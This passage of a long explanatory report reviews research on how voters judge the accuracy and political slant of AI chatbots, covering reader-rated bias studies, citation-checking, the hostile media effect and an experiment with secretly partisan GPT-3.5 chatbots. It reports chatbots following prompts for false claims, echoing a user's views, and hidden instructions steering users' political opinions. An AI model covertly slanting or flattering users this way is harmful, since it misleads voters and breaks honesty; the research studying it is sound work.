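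Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still uses the same method and 1,350 pairs. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that asks for false claims, if the claims seem to do little harm. A good score with Anthropic's instructions therefore doesn't guarantee even-handed answers from another company's chatbot built on the same model. Anthropic lets such companies configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

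### US rules for government purchases

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers to factual questions and openness about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that must not shape their answers. Critics can fairly object that this definition of neutrality singles out one side's ideas.

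The Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Under the guidance, contracts must require compliance with the two principles, vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the rules. The guidance does not set a passing score for any test of political bias.

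The order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A secret fine-tuning run like RightWingGPT's would clearly break this rule. The leftward shift from ordinary tuning might not, because nobody has shown that developers intended it. The order also covers only what federal agencies buy, so a company can still offer the public a chatbot with any slant.

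## How users judge whether an answer is accurate

A voter usually has to judge a chatbot's answer using only that answer and what they already know about the parties, whereas Anthropic can check a chatbot with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Voters who know little, which may be why they asked, have to go by how the answer is written, whether it sounds plausible and whether it includes links.

### A voting chatbot before the 2024 European election

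*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that combined ordinary chat with a voting advice application (VAA). Researchers at Saarland University built it on GPT-4o, and 331 people in Germany tried it in the week before the European election of June 2024.

Users could first ask anything about the election. Then they chose parties and topics, and the chatbot gave them ten statements, one at a time. They responded on a three-point scale, as in Wahl-O-Mat, but could also explain their position or ask what a term meant. The chatbot compared each reply with the positions of the chosen parties, and at the end it ranked the parties. A typical session lasted about ten minutes. Only 39 percent of participants responded to all ten statements, so most never saw the ranking.

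In the open part, participants asked 555 questions. About 31 percent concerned a particular party (for example, "What does the CDU stand for?"), and 23 percent concerned a policy topic. A quarter were unrelated to the election.

The researchers gave the chatbot no party texts to search because they wanted to see how people react to a language model on its own. They thought extra components might change how participants saw its truthfulness and bias. Whatever the chatbot told people about the parties therefore came from its training.

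Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate the chatbot's information on the various political perspectives had been, and 56.1 percent gave it a 6 or a 7. Most also thought it had treated the parties evenly.

Zhu and colleagues did not compare these ratings with the chatbot's actual accuracy, so the 56.1 percent measures only perceived accuracy. The actual accuracy may have been much lower. In Dalerci and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got only 62.4 percent of German parties' positions right without documents. That test covered other elections, so it doesn't give the Saarland chatbot's error rate, but it makes it very unlikely that the 331 conversations contained no mistakes.

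The researchers then interviewed ten participants for half an hour each, choosing people with different politics and different attitudes to AI. None of the ten recalled a specific false statement. Most trusted the chatbot to some degree. They cited its professional tone (one called it "scientific"), its coherent arguments, and party recommendations that matched what they had learned when preparing to vote in the past.

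Tone is a poor guide to accuracy, because a language model writes wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. Plausibility isn't much better. For example, Wahl.chat gave three sensible-sounding reasons for its claim that the FDP could be opposed to new gas heating. Comparing an answer with what the voter already knows does help, but only on topics the voter knows about, and a mistaken belief will make a correct answer look wrong.

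Many of the interviewees knew that chatbots make mistakes. One remembered ChatGPT giving a mathematical explanation that turned out to be half right, and another would "never blindly rely on it" for an election. Yet few questioned anything this chatbot told them. One interviewee, who had never used a language model and disliked AI, accepted its recommendations at face value until reminded that they might be inaccurate. This person then noticed that the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed.

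The participants differed from typical German voters. Their median age was 30, and they favoured the Greens more than the electorate did (23.6 percent against 11.9 percent of the vote) and the CDU/CSU less (6.9 percent against 30 percent). About half used a chatbot every week, and 88 percent had used Wahl-O-Mat, against an estimated 37 percent of German voters. People with this much practice should be better than average at catching a wrong party position. They may also be more comfortable with AI, which would raise their ratings.

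To find out whether ratings follow accuracy, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots can signal their reliability, therefore uses answers already known to be correct or incorrect. Each participant sees an example conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine that contains one of these answers, with a source label, some indication of confidence, both, or neither. Participants rate the answer's accuracy before they learn the correct answer. A version with party positions would show whether voters give lower ratings to an answer that reverses a party's position than to one that states it correctly.

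### Feeling informed and being informed

Participants in the Saarland study mostly agreed that they had gained a better understanding of the political landscape, with a median of 5 out of 7. People without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain as people with a master's or higher. This is consistent with real learning, since they may have had more to learn. But people who viewed AI positively had about three times the odds of those who viewed it negatively. Learning is a harder explanation to support there, so some of the reported gain probably reflects how people feel about the technology.

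Dutch experiments that also asked factual questions show that people can feel better informed without knowing more. In *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022), 229 people used either a normal voting advice application (VAA) or one with a chatbot that explained the statements from prepared answers. Chatbot users felt they knew more and also answered more factual questions correctly. But in a later laboratory experiment with 93 students during the 2023 Dutch election, users of such a chatbot felt better informed than users of a normal VAA but did no better on the factual questions. A follow-up with 144 people outside the laboratory found largely the same result.

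The best evidence that people learn party positions from a grounded chatbot comes from the United States. Political scientists Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez built the VAA Bot, which asks users which issues matter to them and discusses where the parties stand, using passages it retrieves from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Macdonald (2026) reports for the University of Toronto that the team ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who identified with no party. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 presidential election.

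Participants' knowledge of party positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues the participants cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. This difference makes sense because the conversations concentrated on each user's own priorities.

The bot had little effect on which party people preferred or how they intended to vote. The preprint *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) likewise reports weaker effects on votes and party ratings than on knowledge. Sevi thinks American polarisation may have made young people reluctant to attach themselves to a party, and that a repeat in Canada could turn out differently. Another possibility is that many already had a rough idea of which party was closer to them, and the details didn't change it.

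A knowledge test is a much better measure than a rating, because the researchers know the right answers. But it gives only an average, so a user who learns nine party positions correctly and one in reverse will know more than before and still believe something false about a party. American users have only two main parties to distinguish, so a similar bot might produce a smaller gain in Germany, where a voter may want to compare seven.

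In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot could help voters learn about California's November 2024 referendums and recognize the limits of what they had learned. They randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that could draw on the official voter guide or to a traditional digital guide, and asked them questions about the proposals. The chatbot's users did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident than those who used the traditional guide. This is encouraging because a fluent chatbot could have made people more confident without teaching them anything.

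Users also rate grounded chatbots highly. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on US elections, rated it accurate and trustworthy. The guide may well have deserved those ratings, but the Saarland participants also gave high ratings to a chatbot that had no political documents, so people can't tell from a high rating which kind of chatbot they are using.

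### When a chatbot speaks for a party

Users' expectations affect their judgements even when the chatbot announces which side it represents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in the US each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 in up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

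After talking with the chatbot in September 2025, participants rated how accurately it had represented the party's views and how satisfied they were, both on 5-point scales. They also said whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. The table gives satisfaction as the difference in points from the first row.

| Chatbot's role | Average accuracy rating | Participants who recognised its stance | Satisfaction |
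|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, agrees | Above the midpoint | 96.5% | – |
| Own party, disagrees | Below the midpoint | 53.6% | −0.80 |
| Other party, agrees | Below the midpoint | 81.5% | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagrees | Above the midpoint | 62.8% | −0.71 |

Participants rated the chatbot as more accurate when it took the side they expected of the party. Liking the conversation doesn't explain this. When the chatbot represented an opposing party, participants were much less satisfied if it disagreed with them than if it agreed, but they rated it as more accurate when it disagreed.

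These ratings may often have been right, because the experiment assigned the chatbot's stance without regard to what the party stands for, and a Republican who shares a Democrat's view on abortion is not a typical Republican. For a voter looking for information, the problem arises when the party's real position is surprising. If a chatbot correctly reported that the Greens agree with abolishing the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars, users could easily think it was wrong, while they would accept wahl.chat's opposite guess.

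The third column shows a more basic problem. Nearly half of the people whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them did not report that it mostly disagreed. Kim and colleagues suspect that its respectful tone softened the message. Political chatbots for voters usually aim for such a tone, so some users may misunderstand a party's position even when the answer states it correctly, and checking the chatbot's text would not detect that error.

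Surprising answers also reduced trust in AI, which was lowest after the conversation among people whose chatbot had departed from its party's expected position, in either direction. Compared with people whose own party's chatbot had agreed with them, the drop was nearly twice as large as when the opposing party's chatbot had disagreed, as expected. A company that tracks users' trust would therefore have some reason to prefer answers that fit the party stereotype.

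### Trust follows the verdict, right or wrong

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, July 2026) shows more directly what happens when a chatbot makes a mistake. For the experiment, the researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One could search only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning view, while the other was limited to right-leaning outlets and instructed to reflect a right-leaning view. Both had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite a fact-checking organisation where possible.

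In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then discussed four headlines with the left chatbot and four with the right one, and rated each headline again. In the second study, 293 people chose one chatbot to discuss all eight headlines with. Participants in both studies first saw examples of each chatbot's news outlets, such as The Guardian for the left one and Fox News for the right one.

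The left chatbot correctly classified 90 to 91 percent of false headlines and 88 to 91 percent of true ones. The right chatbot correctly classified 85 to 91 percent of false headlines and 80 to 86 percent of true ones. The table shows the average change in trust in the headlines.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, verdict "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
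| True headline, verdict "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, verdict "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, verdict "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Talking with the chatbot and seeing its reasons and sources therefore did very little to protect people from its errors. Participants resisted the chatbot somewhat more when it called a false headline true. They had trusted false headlines less than true ones from the start, so some may have had good reason to doubt the verdict.

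Part of the change may come from the procedure. People who rate a headline, have to discuss it with a fact-checker and then rate it again may feel they ought to change their rating. That would exaggerate the effect of both right and wrong verdicts, but it wouldn't explain why people failed to tell them apart.

The answer "unverifiable" also affected trust in headlines. It lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, by 0.49 and 0.66 points. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in the first study but rose by 0.19 in the second. Some readers apparently take "I can't confirm this" to mean "this is probably false". Voters could misread a grounded chatbot in the same way when it correctly reports that a programme doesn't settle a question.

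In these studies, the chatbot's verdict affected participants' trust in a headline much more than its perceived politics did. When the chatbot called a false headline false, participants trusted the headline less, whether or not they saw the chatbot as politically close. The exception was that a correct "True" verdict on a headline that suited the other side raised trust less when participants also saw the chatbot as politically distant, though this pattern was clear only in the first study.

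When people could choose a chatbot, though, their choice depended heavily on their politics. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left chatbot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right chatbot. Most conservatives therefore picked the chatbot that was slightly less accurate, especially on true headlines. They couldn't have known this in advance, because they had only a list of familiar news outlets to go on.

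Both chatbots also had an easier task than answering many voters' questions, because the false headlines all came from fact-checking sites, whose articles a web search could find. A chatbot is likely to be wrong more often about a small party's pension plans, and nothing in these results suggests that users would trust those wrong answers less.

### Whether people check the links

Nine of the ten Saarland interviewees wanted the chatbot to give references. One interviewee explained that people who don't trust the chatbot could then read the original. Wahl.chat and Electify already provide references, but these only help users who check them.

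Most users don't often check an answer's citations, according to Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024 they had 303 people ask ten questions each on any subject. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over one. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent.

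Even that figure overstates how much people checked, because someone can see a web address without reading the page. About 42 percent of the people with citations looked at one at least once during the experiment. The share was 25 percent among those who got one citation per answer and 58 percent among those who got five, although it is easier to move the mouse over a citation number by accident when there are five.

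Citations raised users' trust in the answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions for some participants, and report that trust still rose. Their own regression seems to support this only weakly. In it, having a citation adds 0.39 points to trust, but a random citation subtracts 0.27. The remaining gain of about 0.13 over no citation could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

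*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides stronger evidence about how bad links affect trust. It reports a preregistered experiment with a representative US sample. Participants trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but links and citations significantly increased their trust in it, even when the links were wrong or invented.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who looked at citations gave the answers lower ratings. This could mean that checking exposed weak answers, or that people checked the answers they already doubted. The researchers favour the second explanation, which fits the Saarland interviewee's view that references are for people who don't trust the chatbot. If so, people are least likely to check the most convincing mistakes. Participants who looked at a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

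Participants checked answers to political questions no more than other answers, but trusted them about 0.31 points more. Ding and colleagues think people tend to phrase political questions to fit what they already believe, and then find the answer agreeable. The researchers did not control what the questions were about, so other differences between political and non-political questions could also explain some of the difference in trust.

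Users of a chatbot that answers from party programmes would learn little from a quick look at a link's address, because an unsupported claim, like the one about Party C and the retirement age, can still link to the right programme. Electify makes answers easier to check by showing the retrieved passages, but it won't show passages that the search missed.

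## How users judge whether an answer is slanted

Readers can check an answer about a party's position against its programme, but they cannot check for slant this way, because two readers can agree on every fact in an answer and still disagree about whether it is slanted. In developers' own tests, a language model judges the slant. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked readers instead, and in 2025 they published the results of 180,126 judgements by 10,007 Americans.

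### From paired answers to a score

The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). In the published examples, the model must choose between two policies, such as raising the federal minimum wage significantly or keeping it where it is (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Other topics included tariffs, the death penalty and school vouchers.

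Participants compared two answers to the same question without seeing which models had written them. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they decided whether one answer was more biased, both were biased, or neither was, and then gave the direction of any bias. Each person made 18 judgements on average.

Slant is easier to judge when readers compare a pair of answers, because both cover the same subject and the reader applies the same idea of neutrality to each. But the judgement of one answer may then depend on the other. For example, a mildly left-leaning answer can look neutral beside a strongly left-leaning one.

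To score a model, the researchers average the readers' evaluations, as Hall explains in *AI’s Political Architecture*. In a simplified version, each judgement that an answer leans towards the Republicans counts as +1, each judgement that it leans towards the Democrats counts as −1, and "no slant" counts as 0:

slant score = ("leans Republican" − "leans Democratic") ÷ all judgements

Here is an invented tally for one answer:

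| Readers | Leans Democratic | No slant | Leans Republican | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Republicans | 20 | 26 | 4 | −0.32 |
| 50 Democrats | 10 | 31 | 9 | −0.02 |
| All 100 | 30 | 57 | 13 | −0.17 |

The score depends on the party mix of the readers. If Republicans and Democrats each judged in the same proportions, the same answer would score −0.26 with 80 Republicans and 20 Democrats, and −0.08 with 20 Republicans and 80 Democrats.

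The average also doesn't show how much readers disagree. A score of −0.17 could mean that 17 of 100 readers saw a Democratic lean and the other 83 saw none. A score of 0 could mean that everyone found the answer neutral, or that half the readers thought it favoured one party and half the other. The separate rows are needed to tell whether an answer is acceptable to both sides.

### What American readers saw

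OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17 in the real study. Readers saw a left-leaning slant on 27 of the 30 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Readers saw no slant on 21 topics, a left-leaning slant on six and a right-leaning slant on three.

When the researchers combined the results for each company's models, readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's, about four times as strong as in Google's. Elon Musk's xAI came second, both overall and among Democrats and Republicans separately.

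For 18 of the 30 questions, readers from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven and thought it was weaker than Republicans did. But on average across all readers, the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of these slants must have been very small.

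The answers on the death penalty show what readers were reacting to. One from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition because the death penalty gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers rated it left-leaning. They rated an answer from Gemini neutral and one from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning.

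All of these ratings concern opinions about policies, so they don't show how readers would judge a tool like wahl.chat, which mainly reports what parties want.

*Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the Polarization Research Lab's announcement of the researchers' public dashboard, covers the original 24 models. Hall describes a later round with major models released by late summer 2025. Readers again saw all except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, but Grok had replaced OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than independents and Democrats did, though even Democrats saw some in three of the five models. Hall discloses unrelated paid work for Meta, one of the companies whose models the study rated.

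A 2026 Washington Post test of newer models examined the arguments in chatbots' answers but did not ask readers about slant. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions analysis shows* reports that Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often. Gab's Arya also frequently gave left-leaning answers, although it had taken the conservative side on almost every question in Brookings' quizzes.

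An article on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, criticises the Post's method. A model that always mentioned arguments from both sides but chose the left-wing policy every time would look neutral in a count of its arguments. Readers who saw the whole answer would probably notice the choice.

### Instructing the model to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance and had people judge the new answers. Readers saw less slant in these answers and rated their quality higher. They were also more likely to trust the answers and to consider using the model that produced them. The instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab, but their interest in using the models rose only modestly.

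The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". A neutral answer about the death penalty from one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both positions and noted that the states remain divided.

Readers may take such words as a sign of fairness even when the chosen facts favor one side. In the earlier example of Party D's plan to charge drivers, a chatbot could call city traffic "a complex issue" and still leave out the exemption for care workers. The neutrality instruction clearly improves how answers look to readers, but we can't tell from ratings alone whether it also makes them more complete.

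Neutral wording can also make an answer worse. Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the decision to each individual. A chatbot that reports party programmes could make a milder version of this mistake by calling a party's position "nuanced" when the party promises to abolish a tax. Users may find that answer fair, but it is less accurate than stating the promise plainly. Hall also told Harrison that a neutral stance can favour the status quo, which is itself a kind of slant.

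In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones, including those that leaned their own way. Hall concludes that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. That may be true of these answers, but if the same people rated both slant and quality, some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

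### The hostile media effect

People with opposing views can see the same report as slanted in opposite directions. Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), using 144 Stanford students and American television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Christian militiamen had killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in September 1982, and the news programmes discussed how far Israel was responsible.

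All the students watched the same 36 minutes of coverage, then rated its treatment of Israel from 1 (strongly biased against) to 9 (strongly biased in favour), with 5 as fair and impartial. The 68 pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9, the 27 pro-Arab students 6.7, and the 49 students with mixed or neutral feelings 3.8. Each side thought the programmes favoured the other, a pattern researchers now call the hostile media effect.

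Partisans disagree partly because they apply different standards. Someone who believes that nearly all the evidence supports one side will think a report is unfair if it gives both sides equal time. But the students also perceived or remembered different content. The pro-Arab students estimated that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 percent unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 percent. When Vallone and colleagues controlled for these differences, the two groups still disagreed about how biased the coverage was, so both causes seem to have contributed.

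Partisans who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they could think of more facts the programmes had left out. A voter who knows a party's platform well may likewise find more to object to in a chatbot's short summary of it.

Vallone and colleagues warn against treating the neutral students' average as the truth. It was closer to the pro-Israeli group's average, but neutral students who knew more about the conflict were about midway between the two sides. American public opinion may also have influenced people who thought of themselves as neutral. The same caution applies to using independents to judge whether chatbots' answers are slanted.

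The effect also occurs only when people care about the issue. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, the researchers surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone. Two thirds thought the media had been fair, but 89 percent of those who saw a bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, when few participants felt strongly about the candidates, the researchers found no general tendency to see articles about the candidates as hostile.

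### Does the effect apply to AI?

The closest tests with AI use news articles. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports two American experiments from September and November 2022 with a total of 1,197 people. Everyone read the same article, which gave three arguments for gun regulation and three against. Only the byline differed, naming a human journalist, an AI system called JAMIE, or both.

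Participants rated how biased the author was on a 7-point scale. When the author was described as an AI, ratings were 0.53 points lower in the first experiment and 0.38 points lower in the second. The drop came from people with a negative or moderate view of AI, while those with a positive view did not rate the AI as less biased. The sceptics may have expected less of a machine and been surprised by the article. Another experiment, *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, also found that people saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted the human ones more.

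The 2022 experiments took place around the time ChatGPT appeared, before arguments about "woke AI" were common. A reputation for bias can now make users trust a chatbot less. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message that the model was biased against their party. An earlier version, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), reports that such messages made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see ChatGPT as biased against their party, and reduced trust in AI and willingness to use it.

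A byline or a message can change how biased people think an author or a model is, even when the text or the model stays the same. Participants in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study did not see the models' names, so a company's reputation can't explain why o3 scored differently from Gemini. But if many participants had heard that AI leans left, that belief could have moved all the scores in the same direction. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact point at which a model counts as neutral.

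### Value-laden questions and partisan readers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think their results come from readers mistaking facts for slant. They argue that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and that independents and members of both parties saw slant on many of the topics.

The argument about values is only partly convincing. People can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone. But whether executions deter crime and how a higher minimum wage affects employment are factual questions. An answer that correctly reported evidence against tariffs might look slanted to a reader who supports them. Hall and colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear, and Hall thinks readers may see even a purely factual tone as biased.

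The hostile media effect can occur without a dispute about facts. It is strongest on the topics people care about most, which for many include value-laden ones such as abortion or guns. Choosing such topics reduces the risk that readers will punish a model for being accurate, but may make them more likely to see a balanced answer as hostile.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is much better evidence. On average, Democrats saw most models as leaning towards their own party, whereas they should have seen a Republican lean if the hostile media effect had produced the results. That perception is hard to explain without a real difference in the text, especially since many of the answers openly took a side.

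The parties disagreed about how strong the slant was, though, with Republicans consistently seeing more of it. Some of that gap may come from the hostile media effect. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, warns that raters' judgements may reflect their own affiliations more than the text, and that the quality of the ratings depends on how representative the raters are.

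For these reasons, the study supports the finding that most models' opinions on these topics leaned left in 2025, but it can't show exactly how far. The neutral answers would be the best place to look for the hostile media effect, because they most resemble the balanced news reports in the original research. If Democrats and Republicans saw opposite slants in them, an average close to zero would hide the disagreement.

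### Perceived slant in Germany

German users of the Saarland chatbot saw much less slant. After the conversation, Zhu and colleagues asked them how fairly it had presented and compared the parties. Of the 331 participants, 9.9 percent said it had portrayed certain parties somewhat more positively than others, and 1.6 percent said it had portrayed some much more favourably, about 38 people in total.

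The low figure doesn't show that the Saarland chatbot was fairer than the models in the American study. Its users saw only their own conversation and gave one overall rating at the end, while the American participants compared two answers and had to consider which was more biased. The chatbot also mainly described parties and matched them with users' views, so it had less occasion to take a side.

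The odds that a user perceived bias were 1.32 times as high for each step to the right on a political scale from 0 to 10 (an odds ratio of 1.32). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a user at 3 had a 10 percent chance of reporting bias, the odds would be 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. For a similar user at 4, the odds would be 0.111 × 1.32 = 0.147, a chance of 12.8 percent. For one at 8, they would be 0.111 × 1.32⁵ = 0.445, a chance of 30.8 percent.

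The chance therefore doesn't rise by 32 percent at each step. The estimate is also imprecise because few people reported any bias. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.6.

Participants leaned left, averaging 3.8 on the scale. If the pattern holds for the whole electorate, a more typical group of German voters would have reported bias more than 11.5 percent of the time.

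The ratings don't show why people further to the right saw more bias. GPT-4o may have described right-wing parties less favourably, or these users may have expected it to. The survey had no question about which parties the chatbot had favoured, and nobody measured the slant of the conversations independently. None of the ten interviewees could recall a specific example of bias. One of them suggested that an independent company should check chatbots and certify them as neutral.

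A German version of the American study would also need a different score, because a single left-right average could miss an answer that favours the Greens over the SPD, or the AfD over the CDU/CSU. Readers would have to say which party an answer helped or harmed, and the researchers would have to report results for each party's supporters.

### Comparing a model's verdict with readers'

Asking thousands of people to judge every new model is expensive, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models were poor substitutes for human judges. The models could follow an instruction to be neutral, but Grimmer told Fox Business that they could not assess bias the way the study's participants did.

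Models can do better when they only have to identify biased paragraphs. In earlier research cited in *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators on this task 92.5 percent of the time. Feroz and Kunst tested a harder task, predicting how a reader with particular politics will react to such a paragraph.

Their first experiment used ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy. A language model replaced emotional and moralising words with milder ones. For each headline, 179 Republicans saw either the original or the milder version, then rated how trustworthy it was, whether it told the whole story and whether they would consider its perspective.

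The milder words made no difference to any of these ratings. Feroz and Kunst also simulated the experiment with six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, by giving each model participants' profiles and having it respond as those people. All six predicted clear improvements. A developer who relied on these predictions would have adopted a change that did not improve real readers' ratings.

In the second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue as well as their wording. This time conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the new versions. Substantial enough changes to the text can therefore reduce perceived slant, so it is not just a projection of readers' politics.

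The simulated readers' reactions generally moved in the same direction as those of the human participants, but some were too strong. Three of the models, o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. All six predicted that the change would work better on people who identified strongly with their political group. The human participants showed no such difference, so the models seem to have reproduced a stereotype of strong partisans.

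A model's errors can also lean in one direction. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. If a developer adjusted a chatbot until such a model judged its answers neutral, the chatbot could end up to the right of centre.

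Readers' ratings and a model's grades can both be wrong about slant, for different reasons. A model is still useful for tasks with a checkable result, such as checking whether a chatbot mentions costs for one party's plan but not for another's. Predicting whether supporters of both parties will consider an answer fair requires evidence from those supporters. Hall suggests that companies could regularly survey small groups of users and train a model on their responses, but told Harrison in May 2025 that models could not yet predict such perceptions accurately. Feroz and Kunst's results raise the same doubt about GPT-5. Any newer model used as a judge would need to be compared with readers from each party separately, because a model that predicts the overall average correctly could still be wrong about both sides.

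## Whether people notice hidden slant, and whether noticing protects them

Participants in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study compared pairs of answers and knew they were looking for bias. A voter who asks a chatbot about a tax plan sees one answer and may not think about slant. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2024) studied people in that position by giving them a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral.

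### Conversations with a secretly partisan chatbot

The 299 participants were Americans who identified as Democrats (149) or Republicans (150). All the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers made them partisan by adding hidden instructions to each message. Participants knew they would be talking to an AI model, but not that it might be biased. They sent about five messages on average.

In the first task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure political topics. One was a topic conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The other was a topic liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. About 81 percent of the opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6 percent of participants sought the model's opinion. Voters might ask about an unfamiliar party proposal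 in much the same way.

Participants gave their opinion on a 7-point scale before and after the conversation. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a more conservative shift were with each partisan chatbot than with the neutral one. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means a more liberal shift. The values are odds ratios converted from the paper's regression coefficients.

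| Participants and topic | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Republicans, conservative topic | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Democrats, liberal topic | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Republicans, liberal topic | 1.2 | 4.1 |

The three values between 1.0 and 1.2 could be due to chance, but the other five are statistically significant. Democrats moved towards a conservative chatbot's views on both topics, and Republicans moved towards a liberal chatbot's views on the conservative topic.

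The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on the liberal topics because the neutral one had already moved people in both parties toward the liberal position. Fisher and colleagues suggest that party affiliation gives people little guidance on such obscure issues. A plain description of a wildlife law may also be enough to make it sound sensible.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor who had to divide leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot a draft budget, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change in each share, in percentage points.

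| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the clearest differences were in education for both groups, veterans' services for Democrats, and public safety for Republicans. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion in this task.

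The partisan chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but they emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked more about security and safety. The invented answers about Party D's city charge have the same kind of slant.

### Why noticing made no visible difference

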